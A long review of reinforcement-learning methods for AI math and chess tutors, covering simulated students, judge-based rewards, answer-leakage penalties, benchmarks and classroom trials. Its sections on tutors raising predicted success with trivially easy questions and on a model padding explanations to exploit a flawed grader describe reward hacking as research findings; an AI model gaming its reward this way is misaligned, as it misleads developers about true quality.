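PedagogicalRL measures a tutor's effect on a simulated student because real students are too few and too slow for reinforcement learning. Records of real learners are also scarce. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large collection of essays by people learning English, the typical learner wrote three. Other developers also replace the student with a model. In some systems the model only predicts whether the student's next answer will be right, while in others it takes part in a whole conversation.

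### Scoring one reply at a time

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each tutor reply separately. For each tutor turn in MathDial, a public collection of tutoring dialogues, they gathered the human tutor's reply, one from GPT-4o, and one from each of two smaller Llama models.

A trained student model called LLMKT then estimated y, the probability that the student's next answer would be correct, from the dialogue so far and the skills that the tutor's question requires. GPT-4o checked each reply against teaching principles, such as pinpointing the mistake and withholding the final answer, and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this rating is r. The combined score is

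s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here λ, 0.5 by default, sets how much the student's predicted success counts. Two replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became a training pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs, without running new dialogues, by making the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the other. The tutor, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first learned to imitate GPT-4o and then trained on 9,662 pairs.

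In one test dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen. The student has mistaken the $60 she takes in for her profit. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. The trained tutor's reply asks what half a dozen cost her, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies scored 10 for teaching, but LLMKT estimated the chance of a correct answer at 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. Their combined scores are 0.795 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a training pair.

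On the test dialogues, the average predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained tutor's teaching rating was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. However, the models that produced these scores had also produced the training labels.

As the strawberry example shows, a tutor can raise y by asking an easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor improved its predictions mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. They consider most of these tasks worthwhile but acknowledge that some require only simple arithmetic. A student could complete such a task correctly, for example by dividing 50 by 2, and still confuse income with profit.

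The evidence for LLMKT is also limited. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer from MathDial, it assigns the higher probability to the correct one 76% of the time. But GPT-3.5 played the students in MathDial, so this result only shows that LLMKT can predict a language model's answers. Two university students also ranked tutor replies at 50 points in the dialogues by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest, but they hardly agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with LLMKT (0.08). People may be bad at guessing which reply will work, so the low agreement doesn't prove LLMKT wrong, but it means that human judgement doesn't support the model either.

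### From the next answer to the next problem

The reply most likely to get a correct next answer can be a poor choice for the dialogue as a whole. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* (2025) warns that a tutor optimized for single turns may give away answers. Suppose a student is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. The question "What is 20 − 5?" will almost certainly get a correct answer. "Why can you subtract 5 from both sides?" may get a wrong one, but the tutor can learn from it what to explain next. Rewarding the tutor for the student's success at the end of the dialogue, rather than for a correct next answer, can make it favour the second question over the first.

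That paper's method condenses the dialogue into a short description of the student's state and learns which type of teaching action works best in the long run. In simulated tutoring on school word problems, it improved students' long-term results by 50% over tutors that relied on prompting. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) trains a tutor to choose the next topic, using a simple probability model as the student. This simulated student produces only right or wrong answers, so training needs no language model.

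Scoring the whole dialogue gives helpful and unhelpful turns the same credit. It also doesn't specify what the student should be able to do at the end. PedagogicalRL tests the student on the problem it has just discussed, while it can still see what the tutor said.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed that test. After the dialogue, their simulated student tries a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can reread its own turns, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. If the student improves, the tutor's reward is based on

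gain = (share correct after − share correct before) ÷ (1 − share correct before)

A student that goes from 25% to 40% correct therefore has a gain of 0.2. If a judge finds that the tutor made a false statement or gave away the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

The new test removed the advantage of giving the answer away, but tutors still did it. A 4-billion-parameter tutor trained without the judge's two conditions gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for one trained with them. Their students' gains were almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't stop a student from copying the solution into its own turns, and Macina and colleagues found that copying helped this student about as much as working the solution out. On a separate test, a scoring model rated replies from the tutor trained with the conditions above a human teacher's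 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the other tutor. The two tutors therefore differed in a way that the simulated gain did not reflect, although each version had only one training run.

The same experiments included the tutor trained by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, according to the judge. In its developers' tests, the versions trained with a leakage penalty leaked the solution in at most about a quarter of dialogues. The new judge also counts it as a leak when the tutor leaves the student only trivial work, which probably explains part of the difference.

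A reward for one dialogue can also discourage teaching whose benefits come later. In the largest tutor that Macina and colleagues trained, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of teaching moves, while assignments of independent work disappeared. Letting a student work alone helps over several problems, but each training dialogue covers only one.

### PEARL: one student, eight goals

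*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated student a record of what it knows. For each problem, a model lists the required pieces of knowledge, and fixed rules based on standard mathematics curricula determine which of them depend on others. The simulator tracks how well the student has mastered each piece as the dialogue proceeds. A separate profile describes how active, persistent and attentive the student is, and how well it understands and expresses ideas. At each turn, the simulator chooses a behaviour, such as asking for help or making a partly correct attempt, and then writes a reply that fits it. Researchers can therefore create a student who knows the method but loses concentration, or one who tries hard but lacks a basic concept.

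This student does not take a test after the dialogue. Instead, a judge that can see the student's state rates the finished dialogue on eight goals in three areas:

- **Correctness:** accurate teaching, no answer leakage, and a complete lesson
- **Teaching process:** manageable explanations, guiding questions, prompts to reflect, and adaptation to the student
- **Emotional support:** an encouraging tone that treats mistakes as part of learning

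If the lesson is incomplete, all eight scores are 0. The judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 803,000 ratings by Gemini 3 Pro. Its preferences matched those of experienced teachers on 82.0% of 300 pairs of dialogues.

Chang and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each goal and average those. Averaging the eight scores directly would be simpler, but a goal whose scores vary widely would dominate. The table shows both methods applied to four invented dialogues with only two goals.

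| Dialogue | Leakage control | Adaptation | Advantage from averaged scores | Average of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |

With averaged scores, the outcome depends mostly on leakage. With separate advantages, both goals count equally, however much their scores vary. This helps with goals on which all the tutor's attempts score similarly, but in dialogue D, slightly better adaptation fully makes up for giving away the answer. A developer who considers leakage more serious would have to give it more weight, which the method allows.

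Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn noise into a strong training signal. If three dialogues score 0.70 on a goal and the fourth scores 0.72, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. PEARL therefore rounds each goal's score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so all four dialogues score 0.7. Rounding can still enlarge a small difference near a boundary, since 0.59 becomes 0.5 and 0.61 becomes 0.7.

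After rounding, long dialogues incur a penalty. For every turn beyond the shortest complete dialogue in the group, the part of a score above the bottom of its rounding band shrinks by 2%. Ten extra turns reduce a 0.9 to about 0.88. If the other three dialogues in a group of four keep their 0.9, this small drop gives the long one an advantage of −1.73 on that goal. When the tutor's attempts tie on quality, length alone can therefore determine which ones training reinforces.

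The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time. In the table, the training judge's scores run from 0 to 100, and higher leakage-control scores mean less leakage.

| Version | Average score | Leakage control | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 63.8 | 5.3 |
| Imitation of sample dialogues | 81.5 | 75.9 | 6.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 74.1 | 16.7 |
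| With separate advantages | 91.0 | 84.7 | 16.4 |
| With rounded scores | 92.1 | 84.7 | 15.0 |
| With length penalty | 92.9 | 89.3 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved the average the most, but it did not reduce leakage until each goal had its own advantage. The length penalty shortened dialogues by more than half, although the score for guiding questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

These comparisons provide little evidence about the value of the detailed student model. Replacing it with a prompted student in the dialogues used for imitation lowered the average from 81.5 to 79.4, but every version trained with reinforcement learning used PEARL's student. A run of the full method with the prompted student would have isolated the student model's contribution.

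The training judge also rated PEARL slightly above GPT-5.1, by 92.9 to 91.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in training, rated GPT-5.1 higher, by 85.7 to 84.2. In blind comparisons of dialogues, teachers preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52% to 38%. But they preferred PEARL to the model it was trained from by 64% to 31%, so the gains from training were not limited to the judge's score.

### StudentSim: learning from real players' moves

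PEARL's student follows a profile that researchers designed. Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois instead trained simulators on the records of real learners in chess, English writing and mathematics. One learner's records are too few to train a model on their own, so they first trained one model per subject on many learners' records, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals. For chess, they trained the shared model on 100,000 examples from 100 players and each individual copy on 1,000 more.

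The table compares the simulator's fidelity and responsiveness with those of GPT-5.4, which received a description of each learner in its prompt. Fidelity is how well the simulator reproduces a person's own responses, such as the move a player chose or the rate and types of errors in a learner's essays. Responsiveness is how often it corrects a wrong response after reading a tutor's guidance. All scores are out of 100.

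| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
| English writing | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves from the position and the player's rating, had a fidelity of 45.4. Its responsiveness was only 27.2 because it cannot take a tutor's advice as input.

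The researchers then used the shared chess simulator to train an 8-billion-parameter tutor. Each exercise starts from a real player's bad move. The tutor writes advice, the simulator chooses a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish calculates how much better it is. This again rewards a single turn, and on its own it would favour telling the player what to do. The individual simulators chose the intended move 99.6% of the time after direct corrections but only 76.5% of the time after leading questions.

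The full reward therefore multiplies the improvement in the move by two other scores. One measures whether the advice follows the intended teaching style, and the other penalizes mistakes about the board, such as naming a piece that isn't there. Small classifiers compute both scores from the simulator's internal state. Eight competitive players provided 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor had written the advice.

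| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the trained simulator, partly because the classifiers need access to internal state that GPT-5.4 does not give developers. That access is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that a more faithful student makes a better tutor. The tutor was trained with GPT-5.4 without the two extra scores, and the largest differences are in the qualities that those scores reward directly. Players rated personalization for a student who prefers guiding questions, which is a preference about teaching style. The difference in guidance quality, which is closest to what the simulated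 move measures, is only 0.23 points. Training with StudentSim but without the extra scores would show how much the simulated student contributes.

### How simulated students err and learn

Given each player's recent history, GPT-5.4 predicted fewer than a quarter of their moves, so a detailed description was not enough to reproduce a particular person's weaknesses. Training on real records helped a great deal in chess. In mathematics, the fidelity score is less informative because it counts correct answers and mistakes together. The simulator has to pick the student's actual answer from a list that also contains other students' common answers. The students had solved 70.6% of these problems correctly, so a program that always picked the correct answer would score 70.6, more than StudentSim's 63.8, without reproducing any mistakes. A separate score for the 29.4% that students got wrong would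 show how well the simulator predicts errors.

Responsiveness measures even less of what a tutor's developer needs to know. It counts how often the simulator, rather than the real student, reaches the right answer after guidance. For chess and mathematics, a language model also wrote the guidance in the training examples, and every such example ends with the correct response, so none shows a student repeating a mistake after reading an explanation. A tutor trained with this simulator could receive full reward for an explanation that a real student would not understand the first time.

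Other researchers have noticed similar problems. In *TutorUp* (2025), which used simulated students to train human tutors, two participants called the students "too smart" and said they "lacked complexity". Macina and colleagues cite a study that found that students played by prompted models "learn unnaturally well", and instead of role-play they use a weaker model that gets the problems wrong without being told to, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also did. The model's errors are genuine, but Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a person's working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions.

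A simulated student can sound real without making realistic mistakes. Chang and colleagues cut off 1,000 real tutoring dialogues before a student's turn and had PEARL's simulator write the reply. Experts shown the simulated and real replies side by side picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. But in 500 of PEARL's practice dialogues, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled only 4.5% of the student's turns as incorrect attempts and found a misconception in 1.7%. Chang and colleagues give no matching figures for real students, but these rates seem low for people who need a tutor. The prompted students used for comparison made even fewer incorrect attempts.

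Testing a tutor with several simulated students gives some protection against the quirks of any one. PEARL scored between 11.0 and 14.9 points higher than its original model with each of three simulated students. However, all three are language models, and if they all learn too easily, a tutor that explains too little could do well with every one.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compares simulated and real students more directly. A model writes each student turn of a real dialogue, and researchers compare it with what the student wrote. This can reveal unrealistic mistakes, but it covers only one turn at a time. To test whether a simulator learns like a student, researchers would have to give both the same lesson and compare the mistakes they make afterwards.

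## Judging tutors: ratings, benchmarks and trials with students

Tutors trained by reinforcement learning mostly learn from judges and simulated students. A judge's scores are useful only if the tutoring it rates highly helps real students learn, and even experienced teachers could disagree about which tutoring does.

In an exchange from *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026), a learner has to write an equation for fencing a rectangular yard with sides x and y, using 500 feet of fencing. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence, so a correct answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The learner leaves out that whole side and writes x + 2y = 500. An AI tutor asks whether the gate takes up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and how to write that side's length with the opening subtracted.

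One teacher might rate this reply highly because it pinpoints the mistake and lets the learner write the equation. Another might mark it down for giving away the idea of subtracting 10 feet. Each could be right about a different learner. Someone who misread the problem needs only the first half of the question, while someone close to giving up may need all of it. This learner went on to write the correct equation, but that doesn't show whether a smaller hint would have been enough or whether the learner could do it alone next time.

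### What the ratings cover

Most test sets for tutors split such judgements into separate qualities. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced MRBench, which has eight, including whether the tutor identifies the mistake, locates it and gives the student something to act on. For each quality, annotators choose a label such as "yes", "to some extent" or "no". Four trained annotators each rated replies by human and AI tutors in 48 dialogues. Two of them separately rated 40 dialogues and agreed substantially, with an average kappa of 0.71. But these annotators had learned the same definitions, and they could agree that a reply located the mistake and still disagree about how much help the student needed.

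*EduFair-Bench* (2026) adapts the MRBench list of qualities for a model judge but leaves out human-likeness, which model judges rate unreliably.

They can also misjudge how much of the work a tutor does for the student, on which answer leakage depends. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated chatbot replies on a five-level scale from no real help to a complete solution. Two of the researchers gave the same level to 95% of 300 replies. GPT-4o-mini matched the researchers' agreed labels on 75.3% of the 150 replies kept for testing. Over all 300, it classed 57 complete solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as complete solutions, so a leakage judge with this bias would miss many leaks.

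MathTutorBench, by Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), includes a learned model that scores teaching quality. The model distinguishes expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy, but the features that distinguish them may not be the ones that help students learn. On the rest of the benchmark, models that solved problems well were not necessarily good at teaching. *From Solver to Tutor*, by Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), found the same gap in a newer set of school mathematics dialogues, where leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but had trouble applying teaching principles. However, *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares replies to the same student mistakes and rates the stronger models close to expert tutors and well above novices.

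Other test sets have separate criteria for each example, like a marking scheme for a particular proof. *StudentBench*, by Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), describes how this works in TutorBench, by Srinivasa and colleagues (2025). Experts write conversations with invented students, and a model judge scores each reply against a rubric for that conversation. The rubrics in *MMTutorBench* (2025) cover only the next step and take off marks for giving the full solution. Criteria like these can take a student's situation into account, but whoever writes them has to decide beforehand how much help is right.

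An overall score can also hide a serious weakness, because a model could gain marks for wording while teaching something false. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tests 11 models on 17 questions about teaching block-based programming to middle-school students. Overall scores range from 49% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to 89% for Gemma 4 31B. Every model gets at least 94% for age-appropriate vocabulary, but accuracy about what the programming blocks do ranges from 41% to 94%.

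### Success with help and success afterwards

Students can do much better while using a tutor yet learn no more than they would have without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) showed this in an experiment, described by Knowledge at Wharton, with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, which, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes. The table compares the two AI groups with the third, using figures from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

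| Group | Practice problems solved, with help | Later test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower scores |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

A reward based on practice results would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last. On the test, GPT Base came last and the other two scored about the same. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm caused by GPT Base, the unrestricted chatbot, but did not improve on ordinary study.

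*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in which Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform that many British schools use, measured both kinds of success. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint about their mistake, while the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them. Human tutors checked every draft and sent 76.4% with at most one or two characters changed.

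| Success rate | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over a hint was 27.6 points on the repeated question and 10.0 points on the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last one. For human tutors, the advantage fell from 25.8 to 4.5 points. Some decline is natural because the topic changed, but a developer who looked only at the repeated question would greatly overestimate what students could do later without help.

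Students tutored by LearnLM also did 5.5 points better on the next unit than students with human tutors. The 95% interval is −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Because teachers could rewrite any of LearnLM's messages, the trial doesn't show how it would do on its own.

Most training rewards resemble the top row of the table. PedagogicalRL's final test and the next-answer predictions used by Scarlatos and colleagues both measure success while the tutor's help is still available. The new-problem test in *The Assistance Dilemma* comes closer to measuring later performance, but the simulated student takes it immediately after the dialogue.

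### Newer trials

Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations, which makes results from different tests easier to compare. An effect of 0.24 standard deviations, for example, would move an average student to about the 59th percentile.

In a two-year randomized trial at 18 middle schools, Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo raised standardized test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Asher and colleagues, who summarize this trial by Oreopoulos and Low (2026), note that practice on Khan Academy without generative AI has an effect of about 0.10 at the same level of use. The median student messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Ratings of tutoring dialogues don't measure this low use, because they cover only the conversations students choose to have. *Rethinking Scaffolding in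 LLM Tutors* (2026) addresses part of the problem by scoring students' uptake of a tutor's help separately from the help itself, but a student who never opens the chat still has no score.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a larger effect from using Medly, an AI tutoring platform, to revise for GCSE science exams, which students in England take at about 16. Students assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks on the final test, compared with 11.39 for those who revised as usual, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. But 30.7% of the 929 students who took the first test did not take the final one. The dropout rate was higher in the usual-revision group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%), so the students who remained in the two groups may not have been comparable.

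*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools improved students' results in supervised, in-person exams. The trial included 7,200 students, and instructors designed the tools for their own courses. Because instructors could build whatever they thought would help, the result does not show that any one style of tutoring works better than others.

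Asher and colleagues tested a style directly. They recruited 400 adults who could not solve a basic fencing problem and gave them three more to practise on. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation alone
- the equation with a standard explanation
- the equation with the standard explanation and, if their answer was wrong, an AI-written account of their own mistake
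- a chat with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions

The chat began automatically, and participants reached the correct equation in it after 131 of their 206 mistakes. On harder versions of the practice problems, which they solved without help, they scored 9 percentage points higher than the two groups that got explanations, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.048). On the two test questions that went beyond the practised skills, participants scored about the same with all four kinds of feedback.

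The guided group also spent an average of 13.3 minutes on the three problems, compared with about 7 minutes for the others. The experiment doesn't show whether the questions helped or whether six more minutes of any practice would have helped as much.

### Whether higher-rated tutors teach more

A direct test would compare tutors' ratings with how much their students learn, but few studies collect both. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 87.5% evaluated teaching quality, while 38.6% measured any later result for the learner or the task.

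Lee, Park and colleagues tested whether their five-level ratings of how much help a chatbot gave predicted exam results. They studied 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course on AI, where students could use the chatbot for assignments but not in the three exams. The average level of help a student received explained only an extra 1 to 2 percentage points of the variation in exam scores, beyond earlier marks and the kinds of messages the student had sent, and none of these improvements was statistically significant.

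This is only weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter. The chatbot had no teaching instructions, and over 95% of its replies were explanations or complete solutions, so hardly any students had a tutor that limited its help. Students also chose what to ask, and those who asked for full solutions may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

In StudentBench, a study by Northcutt and colleagues, 2,383 people, mostly students, worked on questions like those in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Each participant took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. Those with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched videos, after adjustment for their starting scores. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than AI tutors, a difference small enough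 to count as equivalent under the study's definition. No group practised alone, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from working through problems.

Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems in pairs. Their preferences clearly separated most of the models, with Anthropic's Opus models doing especially well, but the learning results did not. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points across the 12 AI tutors that taught both the mathematical and verbal parts, and a test found no significant difference among them (p = 0.755). Each average is uncertain by at least two points in either direction, so two tutors could differ by three points without the study detecting it. The experts also rated only the lesson plans and practice problems, not the tutoring conversations.

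In mathematics, the experts' ratings did agree with one result from students, who disputed fewer answers from the AI tutors whose practice problems the experts preferred. This difference may matter more over a semester than in a single hour.

The researchers used six simple rules to detect signs of good teaching in the conversations, such as asking for an explanation or inviting an early attempt at a problem. On average, sessions with Claude Opus 5 showed 89% of these signs and sessions with human tutors showed 61%. Yet students gained less with Opus 5 (12.6 points) than with human tutors (14.9 points). Across the 12 AI tutors, the rank correlation between these percentages and students' gains is about zero.

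The rules use only wording and the order of turns, and the human tutors spoke while the AI tutors typed. Northcutt and colleagues say they did not validate the rules as predictors of learning. A model judge can analyze a dialogue more closely, but it also needs to be validated against learning. Chang and colleagues, for example, checked PEARL's judge against teachers' preferences, not against what students learned.

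In the mathematics sessions, what students did was a better guide to how much they gained. Students who answered ten more practice problems correctly on the first attempt gained 5.6 points more on average, after adjustment for starting score and tutor. This could be because practice helps, or because quicker learners get more problems right in an hour. The researchers also chose this measure after comparing many others.

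No published trial appears to isolate the effect of a reasoning-quality reward on real students' learning. Google fine-tuned LearnLM for teaching, but the trial with Eedi did not compare it with a version that lacked this training. In the closest use of reinforcement learning that Adak and colleagues describe, Chung and colleagues (2026) used it to choose the order and difficulty of practice problems. Over five months in high schools, students with this adaptive order did better on an unassisted final exam than students with a fixed order. Both groups had an AI tutor, so the result supports rewarding a good choice of problems but does not test whether to reward a particular way of discussing them.

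### When a direct answer may be better

Penalizing a tutor for giving answers makes sense only if working out the next step is worth the student's time and patience. The teachers who supervised LearnLM often decided that it wasn't. Of the drafts they changed, 44.3% (about 11% of everything LearnLM wrote) needed a different pace to avoid exasperating the student. All five teachers interviewed raised this problem. One said that when LearnLM asked for deeper reflection after a student had already found the answer, the student would typically respond, "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

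*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the best evidence that students can learn from a chatbot that withholds nothing. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the laboratory groups could use any AI tool, and the other half could use none. On a test taken without help immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations.

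Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The 9% who mostly had it do the work submitted better essays than students without AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote another essay without help a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so differences between them could partly explain this result.

These results may be consistent with those from Turkey. A student who asks a chatbot to explain gene editing still has something to understand and write about, but one who asks for the solution to an algebra exercise may have no work left. Contractor and Reyes also fixed the maximum study time, so students had little to gain by finishing early. A reward that treats every direct explanation as leakage would penalize the explanation of gene editing as well as the algebra solution.

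Asher and colleagues found that explanations did not reliably improve test scores compared with just showing the correct equation, although participants thought explanations were more helpful. For a learner with little time, seeing the answer and moving on to another problem may be a reasonable choice.

In this experiment, however, the group given guiding questions reported 0.39 standard deviations less frustration than the groups given explanations, although the researchers had predicted that participants would feel guiding questions took more time and effort. Participants who had known the least at the start benefited most from the reduction in perceived time and effort. Participants who corrected more of their mistakes in the chat were also less frustrated and did better on the test, though they may simply have been the stronger learners.

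The way this tutor withheld answers may explain the difference from LearnLM. It stopped asking questions once the participant had a correct equation, and if there was none after six replies, it gave the answer and explained it. Participants did not solve the problem in the chat after 75 of their 206 mistakes, so the tutor probably had to give the answer in many of those cases. A judge that rejected every dialogue containing the answer would penalize the tutor each time it did this. A fair judge would consider what the student had already tried, as a teacher would when deciding whether to ask another question.

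## When the grader's mistakes shape the training

A grader's mistakes can change what a model learns, but in proof writing and tutoring it is hard to measure how much without reliable grades. The QED-Nano team checked only 28 proofs by hand. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing a task in which a program can compute the exact quality of every explanation. They trained models on flawed grades and used the exact ones to measure how the true quality changed.

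### A task with exact grades

The model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. Each feature has a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests. The policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines whether it is allowed or blocked.

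A program can therefore work out which features mattered by holding some of them fixed and trying every combination of the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are enough to explain it. They form a minimal reason if removing any one of them would make the rest insufficient. Suppose a policy blocks interns from sending credentials to public websites and allows everything else. When it blocks a request, the only minimal reason is that the sender is an intern, the data are credentials and the destination is a public website.

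The model writes two to four sentences, and another program identifies the features they cite. The exact score is calculated from two numbers:

precision = cited features that belong to some minimal reason ÷ all cited features

recall = largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Explanations also lose points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the three relevant features scores 1. If it adds five irrelevant ones, its recall is still 1 but its precision falls to 3/8, and it scores 0.55. The score measures only the choice of reasons, not whether the sentences are clear or follow from one another.

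### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues built several graders, each with a different flaw. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different exact scores. A tie counts as half an error. The test explanations included complete, partial and padded ones, and some that stated the wrong decision.

Like QED-Nano's measure of a judge's error, selection error ignores a constant shift in the scores, which would not affect GRPO. The researchers also recorded whether a grader's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

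They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on each grader's scores for 150 steps, with eight explanations per group. The last column of the table gives the average exact score afterwards on 96 requests from policies that the model had not seen. Entries with two numbers show the results of two runs. The score before this training was 0.731.

| Grader | Selection error | Average bias | True quality after training |
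|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Measures recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
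| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

### What the models learned

Training on the exact score raised true quality to a mean of 0.871, so the model could learn the task. The grader that checked only whether the cited features were enough could not detect irrelevant padding. In its first run, its score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. The model learned to cite more features per explanation, rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became slightly shorter, so a limit on length would not have caught the padding. The recall-only grader also failed to detect padding, and the model learned to pad its explanations there too.

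The grader that checked only the decision usually gave all eight explanations in a group the same score, because almost every explanation stated the decision correctly. As a result, GRPO had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and true quality stayed about the same.

The language-model judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm in its single run. Neither did the grader with the missing rule, which still ranked most explanations correctly even though its scores were more than 0.3 too low on average by the end.

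Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on selection error, on the share of training steps in which scores differ, and on the direction of the bias. Their fitted formula is

loss of quality ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with differing scores

where β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. They argue that an optimistic grader rewards a bad habit that the model can keep developing, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes the signal from good explanations. They therefore recommend erring on the side of pessimism.

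The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than the two values of β suggest. The padding-blind grader and the one with 15% random misreadings had similar selection errors. Over the full runs, quality was 0.204 and 0.232 lower than with exact training for the first grader, and 0.193 and 0.223 lower for the second. The padding-blind grader looks more harmful in the formula because its scores differed in only 55% to 66% of steps, so it caused a similar loss in fewer updates.

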